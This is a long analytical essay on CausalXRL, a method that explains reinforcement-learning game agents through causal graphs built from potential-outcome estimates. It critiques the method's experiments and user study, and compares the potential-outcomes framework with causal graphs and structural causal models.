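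The rule can also miss real effects that change sign. If a barracks leads to more Light soldiers when the agent has many workers and fewer when it has few workers, the samples lie on both sides of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that sorts the samples into clusters with similar covariates and similar effects, and draws an arrow if any cluster has a consistent nonzero effect. Here, the states with many workers would form one cluster and those with few would form another, and either would be enough to produce an arrow.

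This variant is much less conservative because it uses the estimated effects to form the clusters. Suppose the true effect is zero everywhere and the estimates scatter between −0.1 and 0.1. The clustering may put most of the positive estimates in one group and most of the negative ones in another, so each group seems to have a consistent effect. An analyst could guard against this by forming the clusters with half of the games and testing them on the other half. Zhang and colleagues report no results for the variant.

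### One graph for all games and one for each state

The global graph contains every arrow that passes the rule across the recorded games. It shows which features seem to affect which others, but not how strongly. In MicroRTS, it includes an arrow from blue barracks to blue Light soldiers.

A local model applies the same fitted BART models to a single state. The analyst enters that state's covariates, and the method draws an arrow if the central 95 percent of the samples is on one side of zero. With only one state, the samples can only be BART's draws. The method labels each arrow with the average of its samples.

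In the main published example, blue has a growing group of workers, one of which is building a barracks. Red already has its barracks and is producing a Heavy soldier. The local model has a positive arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged soldiers, and negative arrows to red Heavy soldiers from both blue Ranged and blue Heavy. Blue Ranged and blue Heavy also have negative arrows to each other. This loop is possible because each arrow runs from a current count to a change a little later. Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a production trade-off, since resources spent on one kind of soldier are not available for the other.

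The arrow from Ranged is stronger than the one from Heavy (−0.88 against −0.55), and the researchers conclude that blue can weaken red by building a barracks and then Ranged soldiers. In the recorded game, the agent built a Ranged soldier, which killed a red Heavy. The researchers also simulated a game in which the agent produced more Heavy soldiers, and one of those killed a red Heavy too.

These outcomes fit the graph but are weak evidence for it, because any player who knew the rules would expect soldiers of either kind to kill some enemies. To measure the effect, the researchers would need to know, across many games, how many red Heavy soldiers would have died without the extra soldier.

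An experiment on another agent gives some support for preferring Ranged soldiers to Heavy ones. Leenders and colleagues trained an agent that takes commands about which soldiers to build. Against CoacAI, it won every game when they told it to build Ranged soldiers throughout and lost every game when they told it to build Heavy ones. But this agent may use its soldiers differently, and the experiment measured wins rather than the number of enemy soldiers.

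The numbers on local arrows are also hard to interpret. The default comparison replaces the state's actual count of Ranged soldiers with the average and then with a value one standard deviation higher, so the −0.88 is not the effect of one more Ranged soldier in this position. Zhang and colleagues do not give its unit either. If the unit is soldiers, the effect is surprisingly large, since a count will rarely change by more than one between records.

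Chains of arrows in the global graph also need to be read with care. Suppose barracks lead to more Ranged soldiers only when red has no Heavy soldiers. Building a barracks might then do nothing to reduce the number of red Heavy soldiers, even though both arrows in the chain from barracks to Ranged to red Heavy could be correct on average.

### Predicting the agent's actions

For a numerical test, Zhang and colleagues ran trained agents for 200 episodes in four games. CartPole and LunarLander (a spacecraft-landing game) have a single agent. PongDuel is a two-player version of Pong, and MicroRTS-Lite is a reduced version of MicroRTS. The features were the original state variables and the agent's action. The researchers tested whether the local models could predict the agent's action, and compared them with a linear model and a decision tree. They also compared the time needed to build the global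 graph with the time taken by PC and FCI, two established causal discovery algorithms.

| Game | Features | Accuracy, CausalXRL | Accuracy, decision tree | Accuracy, linear model | Seconds, CausalXRL | Seconds, PC | Seconds, FCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 91.4% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 88.7% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 0.3 | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 90.2% | 88.3% | 81.5% | 0.5 | 23.2 | 8.7 |
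| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 86.0% | 80.3% | 75.3% | 0.5 | 20.9 | 7.4 |

CausalXRL was more accurate than the linear model in all four games and more accurate than the tree in all but CartPole. Its lead over the tree was largest in MicroRTS-Lite, at 5.7 percentage points. F1-scores, which combine missed and mistaken predictions for each action, followed the same pattern.

To make a prediction, the researchers fitted a separate BART model for each feature with an arrow into the action, using that feature and the features that the global graph had not identified as causes. They then averaged the models' predictions, giving more weight to stronger arrows. The baselines used all the state features directly.

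The gain in accuracy may therefore come from BART rather than the graph. A sum of many trees usually predicts better than a single tree, whatever the causal structure. Fitting one BART model to all the state features, without a graph, would separate the two explanations, but the baselines did not include that model. They also did not include any other method for explaining agents. Zhang and colleagues left out the earlier method that relies on an expert's graph because it attaches effects to individual actions, while the arrows in their graph can reflect many simultaneous actions by both players.

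The test also covers only moments when the local model had at least one arrow into the action, because without an arrow the method has nothing to predict from. The published results do not include the number of moments this excluded. If the local model had an arrow only when the choice was fairly obvious, the accuracy would be lower over whole games.

Even perfect accuracy in predicting actions would not validate the strategic graphs. The test uses arrows from state variables to an action, while the strategic graphs, which are meant for human readers, have arrows between counts, such as from blue Ranged to red Heavy, and no action to predict. A feature can also predict an action without influencing it. For example, if a policy responds only to a nearby enemy, and enemies usually approach late in the game, elapsed time will help predict the action even though the policy does not use it.

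*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common way to test an explanation, which is to remove the features or states it marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. If removing them makes little difference, the explanation probably picked out the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test.

### How fast is it?

In MicroRTS-Lite, CausalXRL took an average of 0.5 seconds over five runs to build its graph, compared with 20.9 seconds for PC and 7.4 for FCI. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps each method takes. CausalXRL needs a number of models proportional to n², where n is the number of features, while the number of steps in the other algorithms grows in the worst case as n to the power k + 2, where k is the largest number of neighbours that any feature has in the true graph. With 14 features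 and k = 4, these formulas give 196 and about 7.5 million.

The comparison treats fitting a BART model as one step, but with the usual 200 trees and 1,200 rounds, one fit requires 240,000 tree updates. Half a second for 182 pairs leaves less than 3 milliseconds per pair, which is far too short for that many updates on thousands of records. Either the models were much smaller than usual, or the timing left out most of the fitting. The times for the other two algorithms also look odd. FCI normally begins with the same kind of search as PC and then does more, yet it finished in about a third of the time. The two probably ran with different implementations or settings.

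Speed is useful only if the resulting graph is accurate, and the researchers did not compare any of the three algorithms' graphs with a known true graph.

### What eight experienced players made of it

Zhang and colleagues also recruited eight players of real-time strategy games through a graduate student email list. Each had more than seven years of experience, and they averaged over 1,000 hours of play. The players learned the rules of MicroRTS and some basics of causality, and all passed a short quiz on their first attempt.

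The participants first watched a clip of play and wrote down the causal links they noticed, then compared their lists with the global graph from the same play. The published results do not include how many links the lists and the graph shared, which would have shown how closely the graph matched the independent judgements of people who know such games.

Next, the players predicted what would happen a few steps after a given state. In one question, they predicted how blue would respond to an enemy that was building Heavy soldiers, choosing from eight answers such as building a barracks and then Ranged soldiers. In another, they predicted which kind of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy soldiers. Each player answered questions under two conditions, with different questions in each. In one condition, they could see the local model but could not look back at earlier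 states. In the other, they had no local model but could look back at earlier states and could see SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features.

The players gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the local model and 4 out of 8 without it. If each player answered one question per condition, four did better with the local model and none did worse. If the local model made no difference, four players whose results differed between conditions would all do better in the same condition with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical conclusions and call its evidence exploratory.

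An answer counted as correct if it matched what happened next in the game. The result therefore shows that the players could read the local models and that the models indicated the right outcome in these states. It does not show how often the models would do so in other states, because the researchers do not explain how they chose these ones. A graph without causal meaning could also help players answer such questions if it summarised which events tend to follow others.

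The players then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| The explanations... | Global graph | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| were satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| made me confident that the agents would act accordingly | not asked | 4.38 |
| let me anticipate the agents' next moves | not asked | 4.00 |
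| were consistent with the agents' strategies | not asked | 4.75 |

With eight raters, one player changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.125, so most of the differences between rows mean little. A plausible reason for the lowest rating is that the global graph does not show whether an effect is positive or negative. One player said users might still want a general idea of the direction. The same player was at first puzzled by the loop between Heavy and Ranged soldiers, but accepted it as a trade-off after the experimenter explained it.

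People's high ratings of an explanation are poor evidence that they understand the agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal using one of four types of explanation. People were right 53.0 percent of the time with videos of similar situations from the agent's training, and between 22.5 and 34.9 percent with the other three types, compared with 25 percent for guessing. How well people said they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and they were often far too confident.

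Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, also concluded that opinion surveys alone do not show whether an explanation helps people build useful knowledge. They used a different task, in which participants chose when to start claiming Social Security with useful explanations, empty ones or none.

The prediction questions are therefore more informative than the ratings. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend objective tests of this kind in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, but warn that an agent's next action may be easy to guess and may reveal little about a long-term plan. CausalXRL's questions concern events somewhat further ahead, which suits an explanation of strategy. A larger study could use randomly chosen states and include some local models with deliberately wrong arrows. If players trusted those models as much as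 the real ones, their trust would depend little on whether the arrows were right.

### Which arrows survive a stricter threshold?

Zhang and colleagues also built the global MicroRTS graph with central intervals of 90, 95 and 99 percent. A wider interval is more likely to include zero, so the graph has fewer arrows.

| Change of interval | Arrows lost |
|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | blue base → blue workers; red barracks → red Heavy; red workers → red barracks; red workers → blue base; red Ranged → blue base |
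| 95% to 99% | blue Heavy → blue Ranged; blue Ranged → blue Heavy; red barracks → blue workers |

The second row includes both arrows of the loop between Heavy and Ranged soldiers, which is part of the main local example. The researchers consider arrows that disappear at a stricter threshold weaker or less stable. The loop could still be strong in the example's state, since the analysis covers only the global graph, but presenting the loop as a general feature of how the agent plays is risky.

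The first row has a more serious problem, because three of the five arrows lost at the default threshold of 95 percent are causal links that certainly exist in the game. Under the rules of MicroRTS, only a base can produce workers, workers build the barracks, and only a barracks can produce Heavy soldiers. A lack of overlap may be the reason. If blue almost always has exactly one base until it is about to lose, few records show what happens to its workers without one. Red's barracks may have no effect on its Heavy soldiers in many states because CoacAI is building something else. In either case, a missing arrow does not mean there is no effect.

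An analyst could use these rules to check part of the graph without new experiments, by listing the links they guarantee, such as from workers to barracks, and counting how many appear. The arrows from red features to red features depend largely on CoacAI's handwritten rules, so the analyst could also compare those arrows with its program, which is public. Neither check would cover the most interesting arrows, which depend on what the blue agent has learned, but if the method often failed these checks, its other arrows would deserve less trust.

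The analysis varies only the threshold, so it does not show whether the same arrows would appear with another set of games, other features or different BART settings. Rebuilding the graph from random halves of the games would show how much of the graph depends on which games the researchers recorded.

### What the graphs describe

Zhang and colleagues call the graphs "causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior". The graphs are meant to match how the agent behaves in the recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning or its network's computations. Zhang and colleagues go further in their plain-language summary, where they write that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions". But an arrow from blue Ranged to red Heavy does not establish that the agent built Ranged soldiers to kill Heavy ones. It might have built them because its training rewarded every new soldier.

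The graphs reflect the game's rules and the opponent as well as the agent. The arrow from blue barracks to blue Light soldiers results from both a rule of the game and the agent's choices, and arrows into red features depend partly on the opponent, CoacAI. Some arrows might change if the agent played a different opponent, even with the same policy.

Zhang and colleagues list two limitations. Their method needs experts to specify the features, so it may not work where nobody can suggest suitable ones. It is also hard to extend to hundreds of variables. With 200 features there would be 39,800 ordered pairs to test, and even if only 1 percent of them received an arrow, a reader would face about 400 arrows. In future work, the researchers want experts to edit the graphs and simulate how the agent's policy would change. The graph would then need to do more than predict what the agent usually does,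 because editing an arrow that merely reflects a correlation could affect the agent quite differently from what the expert intended.

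## Why choose potential outcomes over a causal graph?

CausalXRL ends with a causal graph, so Zhang and colleagues have nothing against graphs as a way of presenting results. What they avoid is having to supply one at the start. Earlier methods took a graph from an expert or an algorithm and then estimated the strength of its arrows, whereas CausalXRL estimates the effects first. The case for working in that order rests on four premises:

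1. Nobody knows the true graph of the features that describe a trained agent's play.
2. An expert who draws the graph may build their own beliefs into the explanation.
3. Algorithms that learn the graph from data are slow.
4. Game features affect each other in loops, which a directed acyclic graph cannot contain.

Zhang and colleagues explicitly state only the premise about speed. They list the need for an expert's graph as a drawback of an earlier method and call their own "fully data-driven", but they don't say what is wrong with relying on such a graph. The premises about ignorance and experts' beliefs are the most natural explanation. Their results contain loops, but they don't give loops as a reason for choosing potential outcomes.

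### An expert's graph

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) introduced the earlier method, the Action Influence Model, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. It is a structural causal model in which each arrow is associated with an action. In their main example, an agent with four possible actions plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The graph connects nine variables, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks. Supply depots and barracks affect the number of units the agent has only when it takes one particular action.

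An expert draws the arrows in the causal graph. While the agent trains, regression models learn from its stored experience how each variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The finished model can then be used to explain the agent's choices, such as why it built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The method follows the arrows from each action to the agent's rewards and finds that the barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had three supply depots instead of one. It therefore explains that the agent needs more supply depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. In a study with 120 participants, the method did better than the baseline explanations, although its effect on trust was not statistically significant.

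Madumal and colleagues defend relying on an expert, arguing that the directions of the arrows are much easier to specify by hand than the full workings of the game, and that they can be tested against data. This is reasonable for links that follow from the rules, since anyone who knows MicroRTS can draw an arrow from barracks to Light soldiers. But an expert can't work out from the rules alone what a policy has learned, such as whether it builds more Ranged soldiers when the enemy has more Heavy ones.

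An arrow that the expert wrongly includes is also easier to correct than one the expert leaves out. The regression can give the extra arrow a strength close to zero, but it never estimates the missing one, so the explanation omits something the agent does. An expert's graph is therefore most likely to mislead when the agent has found a strategy the expert did not expect, which is also when an explanation would be most useful.

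CausalXRL reduces this risk but does not remove it, because experts still choose the features. If no expert proposes the safety of the base as a feature, no arrow can start from it.

Zhang and colleagues also object to tying arrows to actions. Soldiers in such games can do little except move and attack, so the graph will have an arrow from attacking soldiers to the enemy base whenever they are destroying it, which anyone watching the game can already see. This and the earlier problem of simultaneous actions are good reasons not to use the Action Influence Model for MicroRTS, but they don't count against graphs in general. A graph of soldier counts needs no actions on its arrows, as CausalXRL's own graphs show.

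### How an algorithm can learn the graph

The alternative to an expert is causal discovery, the inference of a graph from data. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published one of the best-known algorithms, PC, in 1991. It relies on tests of conditional independence, which check whether one variable still helps to predict another when certain other variables are held fixed. The algorithm has four steps:

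1. Draw a line without arrowheads between every two variables.
2. Test each pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then two, and so on. If any test finds independence, remove the line and record which variables were held fixed.
3. Look for variables X and Y that have no line between them but both have a line to Z. If Z was not among the variables held fixed when X and Y became independent, Z is a collider, so draw arrows from X and Y into it.
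4. Add an arrowhead to any remaining line if the opposite direction would create another collider or a loop.

Suppose that workers affect the number of barracks, barracks affect the number of Light soldiers, and nothing else connects the three. Every pair is correlated, so PC keeps all three lines at first. With barracks held fixed, the number of workers no longer helps to predict the number of Light soldiers, and PC removes the line between them. Barracks cannot be a collider, because holding them fixed is what made the other two independent. PC then stops with two lines and no arrowheads, because three graphs fit equally well:

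- workers → barracks → Light soldiers
- workers ← barracks → Light soldiers
- workers ← barracks ← Light soldiers

Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them however much data there is. Wang and colleagues explain that assumptions about the form of the equations sometimes make it possible to distinguish them. For example, the data determine the whole graph if every effect is linear and the noise terms are independent and all non-normal.

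PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from coincidence. Suppose that an extra barracks lets the agent produce two more Light soldiers, but the resources spent on it could have produced two. If these effects cancel exactly, the number of barracks and the number of Light soldiers can be independent, even though barracks affect Light soldiers both directly and through resources. PC would then remove the line between barracks and Light soldiers. Because both would still have a line to resources, PC would treat resources as a collider and draw an arrow in the wrong direction, from Light soldiers to resources.

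Exact cancellation is very unlikely if the strengths of the effects are arbitrary. But Wang and colleagues point out that near-cancellation can be common, and with limited data it is hard to tell from exact cancellation. Trained agents may also produce cancellations systematically. An agent that replaces every soldier it loses will keep its army the same size whatever the enemy does, so the data may show no link between enemy attacks and army size.

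PC also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. The FCI algorithm drops this assumption. It starts much like PC, then runs further tests. In its graph, a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, and a circle at the end of a line means that the data do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. FCI assumes less about hidden variables than CausalXRL, which needs ignorability and so has to treat the measured features as sufficient.

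### Using time to simplify the search

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) adapted causal discovery to explain agents without a graph supplied by an expert. They assume that, given the current state and action, the variables in the next step arise independently of one another. Arrows therefore run only from the current state and action to the next state and to outcomes such as a failed move. Because every arrow points forward in time, there is no need to choose between Markov equivalent graphs.

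Variable i then has an arrow to next-step variable j if and only if the two are dependent when all the other current variables are held fixed. One example is a world with two places and a vacuum cleaner that can move left, move right or suck up dirt. Whether the left place is clean at the next step depends on whether it is clean now, where the cleaner is and what the cleaner does. It does not depend on whether the right place is clean now, so there is no arrow from the right place's current state to the left place's next state.

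After finding the causal arrows, Yu and colleagues train a neural network for each next-step variable, using only that variable's direct causes as inputs. The network's internal weights indicate how much each cause matters under a given action. To explain an action, the method simulates the likely next steps and traces the arrows from the current state to later rewards.

This rule is similar to CausalXRL's. Both methods take one pair of features at a time and test whether the current value of one helps predict a later value of the other, or a change in it, with the remaining features held fixed. Yu and colleagues' rule also holds the action and the current value of the outcome feature fixed, and it can detect any kind of dependence. CausalXRL omits the outcome's current value and tests only for a difference in the mean between two values of the treatment. Zhang and colleagues describe one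 approach as graph learning and the other as potential outcomes, but the calculations differ much less than a reader would expect from these names.

### What the complexity figures count

Zhang and colleagues support the premise about speed with the two formulas given earlier, O(n²) for CausalXRL and O(n^(k+2)) for algorithms based on independence tests. O notation describes how fast a number grows, ignoring constant factors.

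The first formula counts fitted models, one for each ordered pair of the n features, and the second counts independence tests in the worst case. PC tests about n² pairs, and for each pair it may have to try every set of up to k other features, where k is the largest number of neighbours any feature has. The number of such sets grows as n^k, so the total number of tests grows as n² × n^k = n^(k+2).

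The earlier figure of 7.5 million for 14 features and k = 4 ignores constant factors, which matter when n is small. There are only 91 unordered pairs of features, and for each pair there are 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 794 ways to choose up to four of the other 12 features. PC would therefore need at most 91 × 794 = 72,254 different tests, and usually far fewer, because each line it removes leaves fewer sets to try.

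| Method | What the figure counts | Formula | With 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalXRL | BART models | n(n − 1) | 182 |
| Causal world model, with one action variable | independence tests | n(n + 1) | 210 |
| PC, worst case with k = 4 | independence tests | pairs × possible sets | 72,254 |

The causal world model also learns its graph from independence tests, but the number of tests grows only as n². PC is slow because it searches through possible conditioning sets, and a method can avoid this search by assuming that causes come before their effects and holding all the other current features fixed. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer CausalXRL to PC and FCI, but not to prefer potential outcomes to graphs. The table also does not compare running times, since a simple independence test can run much faster than a BART model.

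CausalXRL does have an advantage over PC because it handles each pair of variables separately, so a poor fit for one pair does not affect the rest. If PC wrongly removes one line, it may then hold the wrong variables fixed in later tests and draw other arrows incorrectly.

### What each framework has to assume

In a structural causal model, the equations for the stage of play L, having a barracks A and gaining a Ranged soldier Y could be

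L = f(ε₁)

A = g(L, ε₂)

Y = h(L, A, ε₃)

where each ε is noise. Setting A to 1 or 0 in the last equation gives the potential outcomes, Y(1) = h(L, 1, ε₃) and Y(0) = h(L, 0, ε₃). A structural causal model thus derives potential outcomes from equations, whereas the potential-outcomes framework starts with them and needs no account of how the other variables arise.

Wang and colleagues compare the assumptions that connect observed data to interventions in each framework.

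| Framework | Link between observation and intervention | How it excludes hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Potential outcomes | Consistency: the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment received | Ignorability, usually for one effect |
| Structural causal model | Autonomy: replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged | Independent noise terms |
| Causal DAG | Modularity: setting a variable removes the arrows into it and changes nothing else | No hidden common causes of the variables in the graph |

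They also measure how restrictive the assumptions are when L, A and Y each have two values. A complete description of a state then has 7 two-valued variables: L, the treatment the state would get at each of the 2 stages, and the outcome for each of the 4 combinations of stage and treatment. These variables have 128 possible combinations, and so 127 free probabilities. Weak ignorability reduces that number to 123, and strong ignorability reduces it to 121. Independent noise terms reduce it to 19, because L, the two treatments and the four outcomes then form three independent groups with 1, 3 and 15 free probabilities.

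Identifying the average effect does not require the 104 extra restrictions (123 versus 19). Most of them connect situations that can never occur together, such as the treatment a state would get late in play and the outcome it would have early in play. Even a randomized experiment could not test these. Wang and colleagues add that a causal DAG does not require the extra restrictions either. The comparison therefore favours potential outcomes over structural causal models with independent noise, but not over graphs.

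Potential outcomes have the clearest advantage when the analyst wants to know one effect and has good reason to believe ignorability holds for it, as in a randomized trial. CausalXRL looks for effects between every pair of features in both directions, so with 14 features it needs ignorability to hold for 182 effects. The analyst is then making assumptions about the whole system, much as someone who draws a graph would.

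### Covariates that do not fit a DAG

Gorbach and colleagues support the choice of potential outcomes in a different way. They construct three cases in which adjusting for covariates gives the right answer although no ordinary DAG easily describes how the covariates relate to one another. Two of them share the equations for treatment and outcome behind the forestry example described earlier:

P(A = 1) = e^(C₁ + C₂) / (1 + e^(C₁ + C₂))

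Y(0) = 4 + C₁ + C₂ + ε₀

Y(1) = 2 + C₁ + C₂ + ε₁

Ignorability holds once C₁ and C₂ are fixed, whatever produced them, so adjusting for them gives the true effect of −2.

The forestry example has undirected relationships. Its four covariates are correlated without causing one another, as the sizes of neighbouring trees might be when their growing areas overlap. They form a ring, and each has a correlation of ρ with its two neighbours and a weaker one with the covariate opposite. If ρ is 0.5, the weaker correlation is about 0.37, the value that makes opposite covariates independent once the two between them are held fixed. No DAG can express this pattern. If the arrows round the ring don't form a loop, at least one covariate must receive arrows from both neighbours. That covariate would be a collider, so holding it fixed would make its neighbours dependent, but in this example they are independent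 when it and the covariate opposite it are held fixed.

Another case has a loop, with C₁ and C₂ each affecting the other:

C₁ = 0.1 × C₂ + ε₂

C₂ = 0.1 × C₁ + ε₃

Adjusting for both covariates still gives −2. The analyst doesn't need to know that the loop exists.

In the remaining case, some covariates completely determine others. C₂ and C₃ are independent with equal variances, and

C₁ = C₂ + C₃

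C₄ = C₂ − C₃

The treatment now depends only on C₁, and the outcome depends on C₄ and the treatment. Adjusting for C₂ and C₃ again recovers the effect of −2. PC could make mistakes here because the distribution violates faithfulness. C₁ and C₄ share both of their causes but are independent, because their covariance is the variance of C₂ minus the variance of C₃, which is zero.

Graphs can also handle the cases with a ring or a loop if the analyst merges the covariates into a single node, C. The result is an ordinary DAG with arrows from C to the treatment and the outcome, and it shows that adjusting for C is enough. Gorbach and colleagues present other examples where graphs are easier to use, including the M-bias described earlier.

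In all three cases, the complicated relationships are only among the covariates. In CausalXRL, however, the loops include the treatment and the outcome. In its graph of MicroRTS, Ranged and Heavy soldiers affect each other, and each serves as both treatment and outcome. Gorbach and colleagues warn that merging variables may not help when a loop matters for the effect under study.

Measuring features at different times helps with loops between them, and CausalXRL already does this by using later changes as outcomes. The causal world model also separates current from next-step variables, so it can represent such a loop in an ordinary DAG. Loops therefore rule out a DAG with one node per feature, but not one with a node for each feature at each time.

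### Are the two frameworks equivalent?

If the potential-outcomes framework and structural causal models can express the same things, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Pearl holds that they are equivalent and that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) works out the conditions under which this is true.

The potential outcomes in a structural causal model always follow two rules, composition and reversibility. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. If an agent given a barracks would have five workers, then giving it a barracks and also setting its workers to five has the same results as giving it the barracks alone. Consistency is a special case of composition. Reversibility applies when variables affect each other in a loop. If setting Ranged soldiers to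 2 would result in 3 Heavy soldiers, and setting Heavy soldiers to 3 would result in 2 Ranged soldiers, then there are 2 Ranged and 3 Heavy soldiers when nobody intervenes.

Ibeling and Icard prove that a structural causal model can reproduce a set of potential outcomes if and only if all the missing ones can be filled in without breaking either rule. The potential-outcomes framework is more general because it does not require this. They also prove that any set of potential outcomes that breaks the rules is a simplified version of a more detailed set that obeys them, which explains the extra generality.

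Suppose an agent has a barracks next to its base and gains a Ranged soldier, but would gain none if an experimenter gave it a barracks in a far corner instead. If the only feature is whether a barracks exists, this breaks composition, because setting the feature to the value it already has changes the outcome. Adding the location of the barracks as a feature removes the contradiction.

Researchers who use potential outcomes may rely on composition without stating it. When some people in a trial don't take the treatment assigned to them, a standard method estimates the effect on those who follow their assignment by dividing the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on the treatment people take. The usual justification is that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, and that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment. Ibeling and Icard construct an example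 that meets both conditions and in which the method gives 0.5, while the true effect can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. If composition is also assumed, the method gives the true effect.

Single-world intervention graphs, which Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced in 2013, combine potential outcomes with causal graphs. To study the effect of a barracks, the analyst splits the barracks node into the value it would have without intervention, which keeps the incoming arrows, and the value a that the analyst sets, which keeps the outgoing arrows. Every variable that the set value affects becomes a potential outcome, so the node for gaining a Ranged soldier becomes Y(a). If the stage of play affects both the agent's own barracks and Y(a), and nothing else connects them, the graph shows that they are independent once the stage is fixed, a condition called weak ignorability. The graph contains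 only one value of the treatment at a time, so using it requires no assumption about how Y(1) and Y(0) relate to each other.

Philosophers disagree about whether Rubin's and Pearl's frameworks mean the same thing. Keith Markus argued that they do not, and Weinberger (2022) replies to him in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*. Markus accepts at most what he calls weak equivalence, which means that one framework can be used to interpret the other's formulas. Strong equivalence would require them to express the same claims in different ways. One of Markus's arguments is that a structural causal model with uncorrelated noise terms excludes hidden common causes, while the matching Rubin model does not.

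Weinberger answers that this compares single models when it should compare whole frameworks. An analyst who suspects a hidden common cause can use a different structural causal model, with a double-headed arrow between the two variables. Weinberger concedes that such an arrow does not show whether the analyst believes in the hidden cause or is merely unsure about it.

Weinberger thinks the main disagreement is about how much a researcher should have to assume. Suppose a voluntary job programme helps the people who join it but would make people resentful if they were forced to take part. A researcher who uses potential outcomes can study the volunteers without assuming anything about the effect of forced participation. Pearl's approach requires a general relationship between the programme and employability, so the researcher has to make an assumption about forced participation too.

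Weinberger's reply is persuasive, and it limits what CausalXRL can gain from its choice of framework. If both frameworks can describe the same situations, a hidden confounder that makes a graph wrong will also make ignorability false. Potential outcomes let the analyst specify less, which helps when the omitted details do not affect the answer.

### Effects without mechanisms

In *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls learning from Rubin in 1985 that a randomized experiment can measure an effect without any account of how it comes about. Gelman accepts this but has come to think that such an effect is rarely useful, for four reasons. Most effects are small, so data alone seldom measure them precisely. Researchers usually want to apply a result beyond the people they studied. They also care about how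 the effect varies, and once they find an effect, they want to know how it works.

One of Gelman's readers gives the example of cholesterol drugs. Doctors decide whether to raise the dose by checking how far the patient's cholesterol has fallen. If trials had recorded only deaths and heart attacks, doctors would know that the drugs work on average but would know much less about how to treat a particular patient.

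The best reply to Gelman starts from his own concession that effect estimates without a mechanism can be useful for screening, where researchers look for clear effects to study in more detail. Gelman also reports Rubin's argument that it is best to start with what the data can show under minimal assumptions. Both points apply to a trained agent, because nobody has a plausible model of its strategy at the outset, and an analyst could use a list of likely effects among 182 pairs to decide where to look. Some of Gelman's objections are also weaker here than in medicine, because an analyst can record many thousands of games to detect small effects, and CATEs describe at least some of the variation.

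The reply is less convincing when the analyst wants to predict play in new conditions. Suppose the estimates show that the agent builds more Ranged soldiers when the enemy has more Heavy ones. The policy might be responding to the Heavy soldiers, or to any enemy that moves slowly towards the agent's base. Both could produce the same arrow in games against CoacAI, but they would lead to different play against an opponent that attacks quickly with Heavy soldiers or slowly with something else.

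## Does the method really avoid assuming a causal structure?

An analyst can run CausalXRL without drawing a causal graph, but the method still makes assumptions about causal structure. It relies on ignorability for every ordered pair of features, and whether ignorability holds depends on which features affect which others.

In data from a single moment, ignorability cannot hold for every pair unless the features have no effect on one another. Suppose an analyst records many games once each, at step 500. The number of barracks affects the number of Light soldiers, but not the other way round. Now take Light soldiers as the treatment and barracks as the outcome. Changing the number of soldiers would leave the barracks as they are, so both potential outcomes equal the observed number:

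Barracks(many Light) = Barracks(few Light) = Barracks

Ignorability would then require barracks to be independent of Light soldiers among states with equal covariates. This fails because barracks produce Light soldiers. The same argument applies wherever one feature directly affects another, unless effects cancel exactly. Assuming ignorability for all 182 pairs would therefore mean assuming a graph with no arrows.

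CausalXRL avoids this contradiction by measuring the outcome later than the treatment. Without that gap in time, adjusting for every other feature can hide real effects and create false ones.

### Mediators and colliders

Suppose a lottery gives the agent a second barracks in half of 200 games, and an analyst records each game once, some time later. The counts are invented.

| Second barracks? | Many Ranged soldiers? | Games | Red has a Heavy soldier | Share |
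|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | 24 | 0.3 |
| yes | no | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| no | yes | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| no | no | 80 | 56 | 0.7 |

Red has a Heavy soldier in 38 of the 100 games with the second barracks and in 62 of the 100 without it. The lottery makes the two groups comparable, so the effect of the second barracks is −0.24. If the analyst holds the number of Ranged soldiers fixed, the estimated effect is zero, because the share of games in which red has a Heavy soldier is 0.3 in both rows with many Ranged soldiers and 0.7 in both rows with few. This adjustment removes the whole effect because the second barracks weakens red only by producing Ranged soldiers.

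The −0.24 is the total effect, which includes every route from the treatment to the outcome. The direct effect, which excludes routes through the features held fixed, is zero. An arrow in a causal graph stands for a direct effect, but a player deciding whether to build a barracks needs the total effect.

Without the lottery, the same counts could have a different explanation. If the agent builds a second barracks because it already has many Ranged soldiers, Ranged soldiers are a confounder, the total effect is zero, and the −0.24 is spurious. The 200 records are identical in the two cases, so the analyst has to know whether the second barracks or the Ranged soldiers came first.

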